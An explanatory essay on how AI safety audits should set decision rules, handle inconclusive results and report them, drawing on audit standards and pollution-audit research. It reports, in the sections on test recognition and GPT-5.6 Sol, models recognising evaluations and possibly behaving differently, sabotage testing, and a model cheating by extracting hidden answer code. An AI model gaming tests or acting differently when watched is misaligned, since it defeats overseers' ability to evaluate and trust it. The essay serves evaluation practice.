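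Gringras found that safety scores have problems similar to those with anchoring, which is not itself a safety claim. His preregistration listed 29 choices that an analyst could make differently, from the grading model to the cutoff length for long answers. In his main check, he varied three of them (which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers) to get 18 analyses. The large effect of the map-reduce scaffold was statistically significant in all 18, while the small effects of the multi-agent and ReAct scaffolds were significant in only 15 and 12, respectively. The analyst's choices therefore matter most when the true value is close to the dividing line, where audits also tend to be inconclusive.

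The scoring method made a much larger difference. An earlier version of the study identified refusals by searching for keywords, although the preregistration had named a language model as the judge. Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings and concluded that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. One measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell by 14.2 points with keywords but rose by 3.6 with the judge. The apparent rate of information leaks shrank from 39.3% with keywords to 4.4% with the judge. Keyword scoring tended to misclassify long-winded reasoning as partial compliance with a harmful request.

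The plan gave Gringras a standard to return to and readers a way to notice the change, though it didn't prevent the mistake. His log of deviations also shows that he ran far fewer alternative analyses than the 1,000 to 2,000 he had planned, and that he replaced the main statistical model. But a plan can't make the chosen grader accurate. If the preregistration had named the keyword method, following it would have produced the wrong findings.

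Some evidence suggests that preregistration helps. Vaccaro cites research in which preregistered studies of people reported smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This fits the idea that preregistration reduces selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways. An auditor has another reason to preregister, since a developer can't easily accuse the auditor of moving a limit they both signed beforehand.

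### Stating what would have changed the verdict

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. Under its criteria, a report should include the conditions that would have falsified its conclusions, and whether the developer registered them in advance. It should also include which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.

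For the chatbot, one sentence would be enough: "We would have called the claim false at 16 harmful answers or more, and verified at 4 or fewer." If no number of harmful answers would have led the auditor to call the claim false, a pass is not evidence that the claim is true. Because the standard covers only reporting, a developer could apparently meet the criterion by admitting that it registered nothing. An audit plan has to be stricter and set the conditions for each verdict before testing begins.

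Another criterion is how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. The plan should set this period too, because nobody will have time to investigate an inconclusive result if the release is due the day after the last test.

### What happens after an inconclusive result

If the plan doesn't specify what follows an inconclusive result, the developer will usually decide, at a point when it has a finished product ready to sell. The main options differ in who bears the consequences of the uncertainty and in what they encourage the developer to do.

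| Consequence | Main cost | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| More testing up to a stated cap | Time and grading; systems near the limit remain inconclusive | Worth paying for if the system is good |
| Same treatment as a fail | Holds back many good systems | Has a reason to allow a long enough test |
| Restricted release with a re-test date | The first users bear the risk | May let the date slip unless permission expires by itself |
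| Decision by a named body | Delay, and the cost of an expert panel | May put its effort into persuading the body |
| Publication without a verdict | Almost none for the auditor; the public bears the risk | Has a reason to keep the test short |

The developer benefits from a short test if the plan allows release unless the chatbot fails, and from a longer test if the plan blocks release unless the chatbot passes. But blocking every chatbot with an inconclusive result also holds back many good ones. If the parties choose this rule, the auditor should still report the result as inconclusive, not as a fail.

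More testing is usually the best first step because it is the only option that reduces the doubt. It needs a cap and a plan for what happens when the auditor reaches it. A restricted release limits the damage if the doubt proves justified. If the developer limits the chatbot to 50,000 relevant requests a month instead of a million, an increase of one percentage point in the rate of harmful answers means 500 more of them a month rather than 10,000. That may be tolerable for rude or careless answers, but not for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, where one answer may be enough. For harms of that kind, an inconclusive result should block the release.

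A named body is most useful when the parties agree about the evidence but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The plan should give the body a deadline and specify what happens if it misses it. Otherwise, the developer could release the chatbot while the body is still deliberating. Publication without a verdict makes sense for research, or when each customer can decide separately, but it is a poor choice for a decision about release because it has the same effect as permission.

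### A sample clause

A plan for the chatbot could read as follows, with more testing as the first consequence and a restricted release as the second:

> 1. The developer claims that version 3.1 of the chatbot, with its standard filters on, gives a harmful answer to fewer than 2% of customer requests about medicines.
> 2. The auditor draws 1,000 such requests at random from last month's traffic to the current version, and sends the first 500 to version 3.1 once each.
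> 3. The grading model in Annex A flags answers that may be harmful. Two of the auditor's reviewers read every flagged answer and 100 random others. If any of the 100 is harmful, they read all the answers. A third reviewer settles disagreements.
> 4. If an attempt returns no answer, the auditor repeats it once. A second blank counts as harmful in the test for a pass and as harmless in the test for a fail.
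> 5. After 500 attempts, the chatbot passes with 3 or fewer harmful answers and fails with 18 or more. Otherwise, the auditor sends the other 500 requests. After 1,000 attempts, the chatbot passes with 12 or fewer and fails with 29 or more. Any other result is inconclusive.
> 6. After an inconclusive result, the developer may release the chatbot to customers who together send at most 50,000 such requests a month. This permission ends after 90 days unless the chatbot has passed a new audit with fresh requests and an error limit that takes this audit into account.
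> 7. If the developer ends access early, it may not release the chatbot under clause 6.
> 8. The parties may change this plan only before the auditor sees any results. They sign and date each change, and the auditor reports it with the reason.

Clause 5 combines the two-look rule for a pass with limits for a fail, keeping the risks of a false pass and a false fail each below 5%. A chatbot with a true rate of 4% fails about 97% of the time. About nine in ten audits of a chatbot exactly at the threshold are inconclusive, so the parties should expect to need clause 6.

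If a chatbot with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% gives 5 harmful answers in the first 500 attempts, it has about an 87% chance of passing with the second batch. Under clause 4, blanks can only make a clear verdict less likely, so neither side gains from an unreliable connection.

### Objections to fixing the rules early

Developers change their models quickly, so an audit plan written in March may not fit the system in May. A research plan can also turn out to be unsuitable. Gringras realised that the questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, tested factual knowledge about AI instead. He registered a suitable set in an addendum and kept the old questions as a control.

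An auditor can make dated amendments to the agreed rules, provided nobody has seen the results they affect. If the developer replaces the model during the test, the count has to start again, because combined answers from two versions don't measure the rate of either.

The parties can also plan for some changes. Vaccaro describes staged plans, which set rules beforehand for using the results of a pilot. For the chatbot, one such rule might be to double the time limit if more than 5% of pilot attempts return no answer. Li and colleagues planned a human check of their work and decided in advance what to do if it did not take place. When they dropped the check, they renamed their measure and withdrew the claims that depended on it.

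If the plan is public, a developer can also train the chatbot to handle exactly the 1,000 requests in it and leave its other behaviour unchanged. The auditor should therefore publish the decision rule but keep the requests secret. To prove later that nobody changed them, the auditor can deposit a sealed copy with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a single character. For details too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in their reports.

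Sealing the requests doesn't stop an auditor from trying many versions of a test in private and registering only the one that gives the desired result. Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried. She accepts that dishonest researchers can still lie, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier. A fresh random sample also helps, because an auditor who has tuned the grading instructions in a pilot still doesn't know which answers the 1,000 new requests will produce. However, a new sample doesn't fix instructions that are too lenient.

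A more serious objection is that many of the worst failures turn up when a tester follows a hunch. Suppose the auditor notices that the chatbot handles Welsh badly, tries 20 requests about medicines in Welsh and gets 8 harmful answers. These 20 requests don't belong in the count for the 2% claim, because the auditor chose them after seeing a weakness, but leaving them out of the report would be irresponsible. For research, Vaccaro proposes labelling such findings as exploratory and confirming them in a separate registered study.

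A safety audit can't always wait for that study, because a single confirmed set of weapon-making instructions is dangerous whatever the overall rate. The plan should reserve time for free exploration, require the auditor to report separately what the auditor finds that way, and specify which findings would stop a release immediately. The auditor could then report both that the chatbot met its 2% claim and that the developer should not release it in Welsh.

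### Who sets the rule today

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Section 10 of the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section.

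Section 10 does not specify a confidence level, a minimum sample or a tolerated error rate, or what an auditor should conclude when the evidence neither confirms nor refutes compliance. The auditor must describe the methodology, so readers may at least learn which rule the auditor used.

The law could still make a decision rule binding. It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that includes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to comply with that framework. If a developer wrote its decision rule and the consequences of an inconclusive result into the framework, the yearly audit would have to cover whether it had followed them. The protection would be incomplete, because a developer may publish a change to its framework, with a justification, up to 30 days after making it. It could therefore relax the rule after seeing an awkward result and announce the change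 later. It would be safer to make any change in a dated amendment before the results are known.

SB 813, one of two laws on the subject that California's governor signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists it as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, and it takes effect in January 2027. The California State Senate says that these organisations must use "credible methodologies" and that working groups will gather views on safety standards. Those groups would be well placed to agree on error rates and how to treat inconclusive results.

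CIO Dive reports that the other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These standards concern auditors' conduct, so an auditor could meet all of them and still use simple acceptance, which passes a system at the threshold almost half the time.

McCaslin and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as a key part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act itself is binding, but Li and colleagues point out that its Article 55 does not prescribe a particular academic benchmark. They read it as calling for documented evidence of what the evaluator measured, how, and with what uncertainty. A developer could properly document a confidence interval of 0.33% to 2.32% and still call the result a pass.

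Where the law sets no decision rule, the auditor and the developer have to agree on one in their contract. The developer negotiates from a strong position because it controls access to the system and often pays for the audit. An auditor can strengthen its own position by publishing one standard rule for all clients, so that any developer who wants an easier rule has to ask for a visible exception.

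## How should an inconclusive result be reported?

When a result is inconclusive under the agreed rule, the auditor has to explain it to customers, journalists and regulators who never saw the plan. These readers need enough detail to see how close the result came to a clear verdict and what could still settle it.

### A model report

After finding 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts, the chatbot's auditor could write:

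> **The result is inconclusive.** Our test does not establish whether the chatbot meets the developer's claim that version 3.1, with its standard filters on, gives a harmful answer to fewer than 2% of customer requests about medicines. From 2 to 6 March we sent the chatbot 500 requests, drawn at random from February's customer traffic, once each. Two reviewers read every answer and found 5 harmful ones (1.0%). The exact 95% interval for the true rate is 0.33% to 2.32%, so the data are compatible with rates on both sides of the 2% limit. The one-sided 95% upper limit, which our rule uses, is 2.09%. On 12 February, before any testing, we agreed with the developer that 4 or fewer harmful answers would be a pass and 16 or more a fail, which keeps the risk of a false pass and of a false fail below 5% each. The plan allows one extension of 500 attempts. After all 1,000, the chatbot would pass with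 11 or fewer harmful answers and fail with 34 or more. It now has a 76% chance of passing if its true rate is 1%, and a 38% chance if the rate is 1.5%. We do not know whether the chatbot recognised our requests as a test, and more attempts would not settle that. This result lapses when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its filters, and on 31 August at the latest.

ISO/IEC 17025 already requires accredited laboratories to report most of the first five items. The other three matter more when the verdict is inconclusive, because readers will want to know what happens next.

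The report gives two figures for the uncertainty because the rule uses the one-sided limit, which is lower than the upper end of the ordinary 95% interval. With 4 harmful answers the chatbot would pass, but its 95% interval would run from 0.22% to 2.04%, so a reader who saw only the interval would think the auditor had made a mistake.

The limits for the extension are stricter than they would be for a single test of 1,000 attempts, because the auditor has already checked the results once. Stating the chance of a pass at two true rates helps the developer decide whether to pay for the extension. A developer who privately expects a rate of 1.5% can see that the result would probably still be inconclusive after another 500 attempts.

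An expiry date stops a developer from quoting an old result about a system that has since changed. The expiry can also depend on events outside the system. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 sets out the assumptions under which its conclusions would also apply to later models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked for the additional assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. For the chatbot, a comparable condition might be that customers don't start using it for a new purpose, such as advice on children's doses.

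### True sentences that mislead

A developer or a careless auditor can summarise the chatbot's result accurately but misleadingly. One way to check a summary is to ask which other results it would also describe accurately. The table applies this check for 500 attempts, using the agreed rule's error limits.

| Wording | Numbers of harmful answers for which it is true |
|---|---|
| "We found no significant evidence that the chatbot fails its claim" | 0 to 15 |
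| "The result is consistent with the developer's claim" | 0 to 15 |
| "The observed rate was below the 2% limit" | 0 to 9 |
| "We could not verify the developer's claim" | 5 to 500 |
| "Inconclusive: 5 harmful answers, where 4 would have been a pass and 16 a fail" | 5 |

The auditor could still report "no significant evidence" of failure after 15 harmful answers, an observed rate of 3%. Many writers also drop the word "significant". A short test rarely exposes even a bad chatbot, so the less an auditor tests, the easier it is to report no significant evidence of failure. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for their lowest assurance level has the same form.

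"Consistent with the developer's claim" is worse because it mentions only one of the two possibilities the data leave open. The result is just as consistent with a true rate of 2.3%, which would make the claim false.

"We could not verify the claim" misleads in the other direction, because it would also be true of a chatbot that gave 400 harmful answers. A reader may suspect that the auditor found something bad and is being polite about it, which is unfair to a developer whose chatbot was one harmful answer away from a pass.

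A count can also mislead if the report omits how it was obtained. Anthropic stated in its sabotage report that 0 of 16 surveyed employees believed Claude Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after a follow-up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them and that the phrasing "somewhat overstates the results". Reporting both counts, five before the follow-up and none after, would have let readers judge for themselves.

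### Doubt that more attempts would not remove

An uncertainty interval covers only sampling error. More attempts of the same kind would not reduce some other doubts, but a reader given only the interval may assume that the auditor could settle them with a bigger budget.

| Source of doubt | Would more of the same attempts help? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts | Yes | More attempts |
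| The same scenarios run many times | Hardly | New scenarios |
| The grader misses harmful answers | No | People reading more of the answers |
| The system recognises the test | No | More realistic tests, or records of real use |
| Nobody has decided what counts as a failure | No | A decision |
| Customers ask different things from the auditor | No | Requests drawn from real traffic |

If the chatbot recognises enough of the auditor's requests as tests, the audit can reach the wrong verdict. Suppose it recognises half of them and never answers those harmfully. If it treats customers the way it treats the other half, an observed rate of 1.0% means a rate of 2.0% with customers, and the claim is false. The auditor could still report a clear pass after making 50,000 attempts, which would narrow the interval to between 0.91% and 1.09%.

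The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would attempt to sabotage safety research. Neither model did so spontaneously, but UK AISI called this "not sufficient to conclude" that models would never do so in real use. It distinguished two reasons for doubt. The models might have behaved differently because they recognised the tests, and the institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios. More scenarios would improve coverage, but the models might recognise those as well.

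Better tests can remove part of the doubt about whether a model knew it was being tested. In work on earlier models, UK AISI improved its testing software so that models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks in it from real use. They could still pick out the tasks designed to test their alignment, at least when asked to. An auditor who reports this doubt should say which part has been addressed and which part remains, because "the model may have known" could apply to almost any test.

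### No formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research faced this problem in January 2026, when Anthropic asked it to look for signs of misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, includes a summary that Apollo helped to write and endorsed. Apollo got access to one early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. The summary ends by stating that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

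That last sentence is unusually good reporting because it tells readers not to use a finding that the developer could have advertised. The summary also makes clear that more tests of the same kind would not have been enough. But it omits how many tests Apollo ran, how often the model mentioned being tested and when the work stopped, so an outsider can't tell how close Apollo came to an assessment.

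Anthropic introduces the summary by writing that the engagement "did not yield conclusive results". This differs slightly from Apollo's report, because an inconclusive result suggests a completed test with an unclear answer, whereas Apollo stopped before making an assessment. In the vocabulary of Ning and colleagues, the reason would be "audit incomplete", not "statistical uncertainty".

The same system card contains a report from the UK AI Security Institute, which had three working days with an early version. The institute had similar doubts about whether the model recognised its tests, but it reported them differently. It said it found no research sabotage and gave figures for test recognition. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models, but when asked which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time. In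 a paragraph on limitations, the institute warned that sabotage might be extremely rare, that the model might wait for a safer opportunity, and that recognition of the tests complicated the results.

Readers of the institute's report can see more of the evidence, but its findings were also easier to use in the model's favour. Anthropic wrote that they "largely corroborate" its own analysis. It could not have written that about Apollo's work, because Apollo had ruled out that use. An auditor who reports a favourable finding with a list of limitations should expect readers to remember only the finding.

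Commentators disagreed about what Apollo's decision meant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, read it mainly as a complaint about time and noted that nobody had said how long Apollo was given. Among the other reactions he collected, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that it was becoming harder to tell a genuinely aligned model from one that was responding to the test. The journalist Dylan Matthews took this to mean that AI systems can act differently under evaluation, which he called very bad. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind thought it more likely that evaluations share recognisable components, which any capable model would notice.

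If Mowshowitz is right, the developer should give assessors more time, whereas if Krier is right, assessors need to write less recognisable tests. Apollo's summary partly supports both explanations, since it mentions new experiments and the time to develop them. One more sentence estimating how many weeks those experiments would take would have let readers judge whether Anthropic could reasonably have waited.

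### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had the opposite problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had several results and no good way to choose between them. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to METR (2026), it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model evaluated with the same software. The time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

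| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR stated that it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

Part of this uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but they would not show whether a model that steals the answer can do the task. That question accounts for the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, a factor of 24, while the interval around 11.3 hours spans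 only a factor of eight. If METR had published only the result of its standard method, readers would have had a proper confidence interval that left out the largest source of doubt.

A chatbot audit's verdict can also depend on how the auditor treats answers that reviewers disagree about. Suppose two reviewers agree that 5 of 500 answers are harmful and disagree about another 12. If the auditor counts the 12 as harmless or leaves them out, the result is inconclusive. If the auditor counts them as harmful, the total is 17 and the chatbot fails. The audit plan should specify which treatment decides the verdict, but the report should still give the results under the other two. Running more attempts would mostly produce more answers for the reviewers to disagree about.

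Although its measurement was unclear, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a legitimate way to report, because a failed measurement doesn't invalidate other evidence about the same claim. But the conclusion then depends on that other evidence, and METR's post doesn't list the scores, so readers can check less than they could with a successful measurement.

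In an earlier report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR followed the more usual pattern of using the measurement as part of the case for its conclusion. It gave a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

Press coverage of the newer report differed in emphasis. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* led with the failed measurement. The Decoder also reported METR's view that the model was not far above the state of the art. An auditor who wants both points to reach the public should put them in the same sentence, such as "We could not measure the time horizon reliably, but other evidence suggests that the model is not far ahead of its rivals."

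### How METR agrees with reservations

Most claims about AI safety have no single number that a rule could turn into a verdict. An auditor can instead express doubt in words, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR divided the argument into 15 claims and rated each on whether the report gave adequate information, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed.

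The auditor agreed with ten of the claims, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one, which was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. The auditor found significant issues with the reasoning behind seven claims but agreed or mostly agreed with six of those. Separate ratings for agreement and reasoning let an auditor report that a claim is probably true but that the developer has not shown it, whereas a single grade would hide one of these opinions.

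METR also writes that it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An auditor who had to report before release would not have had this evidence. In the review, METR marks the issues that Anthropic resolved in private correspondence, so readers know where METR relied on information they can't see. An appendix lists the criticisms that METR dropped after Anthropic revised its report, including two significant ones. When METR (2026) announced the review on 12 March, it put its agreement with the conclusion and its main reservation in consecutive sentences, which makes it a little harder to quote one without the other.

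The scale still has no grade for a problem that leaves METR unable to tell whether a report's key conclusion is right. METR defines a "significant issue" as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim or part of it without affecting the key conclusion. The next grade up, a "critical issue", is severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. In the chatbot example, the equivalent would be a scale with one grade for a pass with reservations and another for a fail, but none for 5 harmful answers.

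Verbal conclusions are also hard to test. METR criticises Anthropic for never indicating how much misbehaviour would be compatible with dangerous goals, and for making few predictions that could turn out false. But METR gives no number when it agrees that the risk is "very low". One reader could take that phrase to mean a risk of 1 in 100, and another 1 in 100,000. A rough range would have committed METR to a more testable claim, although it might have suggested more precision than the evidence allowed.

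### What financial auditors write

Financial auditors have standard wording for reporting inconclusive results. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish version of an international standard, explains when an auditor must depart from the normal, "unmodified" opinion that a company's accounts are in order. The type of opinion depends on whether the auditor found errors or lacked evidence, and on whether the effects are "pervasive", which roughly means that they could distort the accounts as a whole.

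| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Closest result in a safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Enough evidence that the accounts contain no material error | Pass |
| Qualified | A material error or a gap in the evidence, with limited effects | Pass on every claim except one |
| Adverse | Material errors with pervasive effects | Fail |
| Disclaimer | Too little evidence, with possible effects that are material and pervasive | Inconclusive, or no assessment |

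A disclaimer is the closest match for "inconclusive". The auditor must state that they express no opinion and explain why they could not obtain enough evidence. They may no longer write that they "have audited" the accounts, only that the company engaged them to do so. Apollo's summary for Claude Opus 4.6 is close to a disclaimer.

A disclaimer is a weaker match for the chatbot. A financial auditor disclaims an opinion because evidence is missing. The standard's examples include destroyed records, an auditor appointed too late to watch a stock count, and managers who block a check. None involves an auditor who completed every planned test and got a result too close to the limit to support a verdict either way. The chatbot's auditor has 500 valid results and can report how far they narrow down the true rate, while a disclaimer gives no estimate. A disclaimer also signals that something went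 wrong, whereas an inconclusive verdict is an ordinary outcome of a 500-attempt audit.

The idea of pervasive effects doesn't apply to a single claim either, because an auditor can't make an exception for the only claim. It becomes useful when a developer makes many. If 19 of 20 claims pass and one is inconclusive, the auditor could write that the system met its claims "except for" the one about medicines. Whether this is fair depends on how much the inconclusive claim matters. An exception for rude answers is minor, but one for weapons instructions could outweigh the other 19 claims.

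Safety auditors could adopt several of the standard's rules about language. IAASA rules out phrases such as "subject to" in a qualified opinion because they are not clear or forceful enough, and the same objection applies to a "conditional pass". Under the standard, the heading must also name the type of opinion. Standard wording makes reports more consistent, which helps readers notice unusual circumstances, according to IAASB, the board that sets the international standards.

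The standard also treats good and bad news differently when the auditor disclaims an opinion. The report must still describe any other problems that would have required a modified opinion. But unless the law requires it, the report may not include the usual section on key audit matters, because discussing them could make those parts of the accounts look more credible than they should. Under a similar rule, Apollo would have had to report any misalignment it found but leave out its statement that it found no egregious misalignment.

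That would be too strict for AI audits. The absence of any egregious case in a preliminary test gives some information that researchers designing the next test would want. Apollo's solution of reporting the finding and stating that it is not evidence is a reasonable compromise. The rule shouldn't apply when the auditor has a valid sample, as with the chatbot, because the 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts are then the main evidence.

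### Whether to publish a verdict at all

An auditor could avoid these wording problems by publishing only the estimate and the interval. Readers could then apply their own standards, which depend on how badly a wrong verdict would affect them. Verdicts also exaggerate small differences and hide large ones, because one more harmful answer can turn a pass into an inconclusive result, while 5 and 15 harmful answers get the same label.

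The main argument for giving a verdict is that someone else will supply one if the auditor doesn't. If the auditor publishes only "1.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 2.32%", the developer can announce that its chatbot's rate was half the permitted rate, and few customers will look at the upper end of the interval. A verdict from a rule that both sides signed is harder to reinterpret. Contracts and laws, such as the Illinois law, may also require a verdict.

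The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, estimated that 3.6% of EU spending in 2024 broke the rules. The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure in the Parliament* reports the confidence interval as 2.6% to 4.6%. The whole interval is above the court's 2% threshold, and the court issued an adverse opinion on expenditure. Parliament decides whether to approve the Commission's handling of the budget, without a recommendation from the auditors.

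The interval is useful even when the verdict is clear. The estimate rose to 3.8% for 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details*, and the court again gave an adverse opinion. If the new interval is about as wide as the old one, a rise of 0.2 percentage points could easily be sampling error. The two verdicts alone would show no change, so a reader needs the estimates to see the rise and the intervals to judge whether it reflects a real deterioration.

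Publishing favorable and critical findings together does not prevent selective quotation. The European Court of Auditors gave four separate opinions on the EU's 2024 finances, two clean and two critical, with no overall statement weighing them. In *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other about annual audit*, the Brussels Times accuses the Commission of cherry-picking the clean opinion on the accounts, although the Commission's spokesperson also mentioned the critical ones. An audit that gives separate verdicts on 20 claims about a chatbot could be quoted just as selectively. The report should therefore open with one sentence that covers all the claims and names every one that failed or remained inconclusive, starting with those that would be most dangerous if false.

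For a single claim with a threshold and a rule agreed in advance, the auditor should publish the verdict and the numbers together, as in the last row of the table of wordings. Readers who disagree with the rule can then apply another. If nobody agreed on a rule before the test, the auditor should publish only the estimate and interval, because any verdict would come from a rule chosen after the auditor had seen the count.

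## Why are auditors under pressure to publish a clean verdict?

When an audit is inconclusive, the developer can't advertise the result, customers still don't know whether to buy, and the auditor has to explain why weeks of work produced no answer. The developer often also decides whether the auditor gets more work. The auditor therefore has reasons to want a clean verdict, even when the chatbot's 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts don't support one.

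### One answer out of five

The chatbot would pass with four harmful answers instead of five, so the auditor only has to reclassify one as harmless. Whether an answer is harmful is often debatable. For example, one of the five may give a slightly high dose of a medicine but tell the customer to ask a pharmacist, and a reviewer who rereads it could sincerely decide that it is harmless.

An auditor who hopes for a pass will reread the 5 harmful answers but not the other 495, so the count can only fall. If this habit leads reviewers to clear one in ten truly harmful answers, a chatbot with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass 5.3% of the time instead of 2.8%. If they clear one in five, it would pass 9.8% of the time. Rereading can also turn a fail into an inconclusive result if reviewers clear one of 16 harmful answers.

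A rule recorded before testing fixes the cutoff at 4, but someone still has to judge each answer.

### What the developer controls

Auditors in most industries depend on their clients for fees. AI assessors also need access to unreleased models, which only the developer can give. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says that its work with non-public models, along with its use of AI products without paying for all the computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR says it does not otherwise take payment from them. Even an assessor that charges no fee can therefore lose model access and subsidized computing power by displeasing a developer.

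Some assessors also have commercial ties. Accenture, which is to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found no mention of this potential conflict in the two companies' press releases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer.

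If several auditors are available, a developer can choose one based on its methods. An auditor who uses the exact interval passes 44% of chatbots that truly give harmful answers 1% of the time. A competitor who uses the normal approximation accepts up to 5 harmful answers and passes 62% of them. Both grade honestly, but the stricter auditor may lose clients even if no one asks it to change a verdict.

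The developer also sets the release date. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. If the result is still inconclusive on the last day, the auditor has no time to run another 500 attempts and must either publish an unclear verdict or find a reason for a clear one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw external auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access. The agreed scope of METR's alignment assessment is narrower than METR had proposed, according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes.

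### Readers who want a yes or a no

Customers add to the pressure even if they have no contact with the auditor. For chatbots with a true rate of 1%, simple acceptance gives a clear and nearly always correct verdict, while the three-way rule leaves more than half of audits inconclusive. An auditor who uses simple acceptance therefore looks more competent to them.

The rule's weakness appears only with chatbots close to the threshold. Customers can't observe true rates, so they probably wouldn't discover the false passes unless a chatbot did visible damage. If customers choose auditors by how often they reach a verdict, they will favour those that use the cruder rule.

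### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how such pressure affects verdicts comes from environmental audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to carry it out.

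The system had strict safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms for false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

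The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-test a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

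Late in the second year, the colleges also re-tested a sample of plants still under the old system. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, but 59% of the re-tests were above it.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
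| Re-tests in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Reported compliance minus re-tested compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The re-tests did not cluster just under the limit as the auditors' reported readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet, so neither innocent explanation holds. The re-tests also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to report a narrow pass by default than to measure and document a very low reading.

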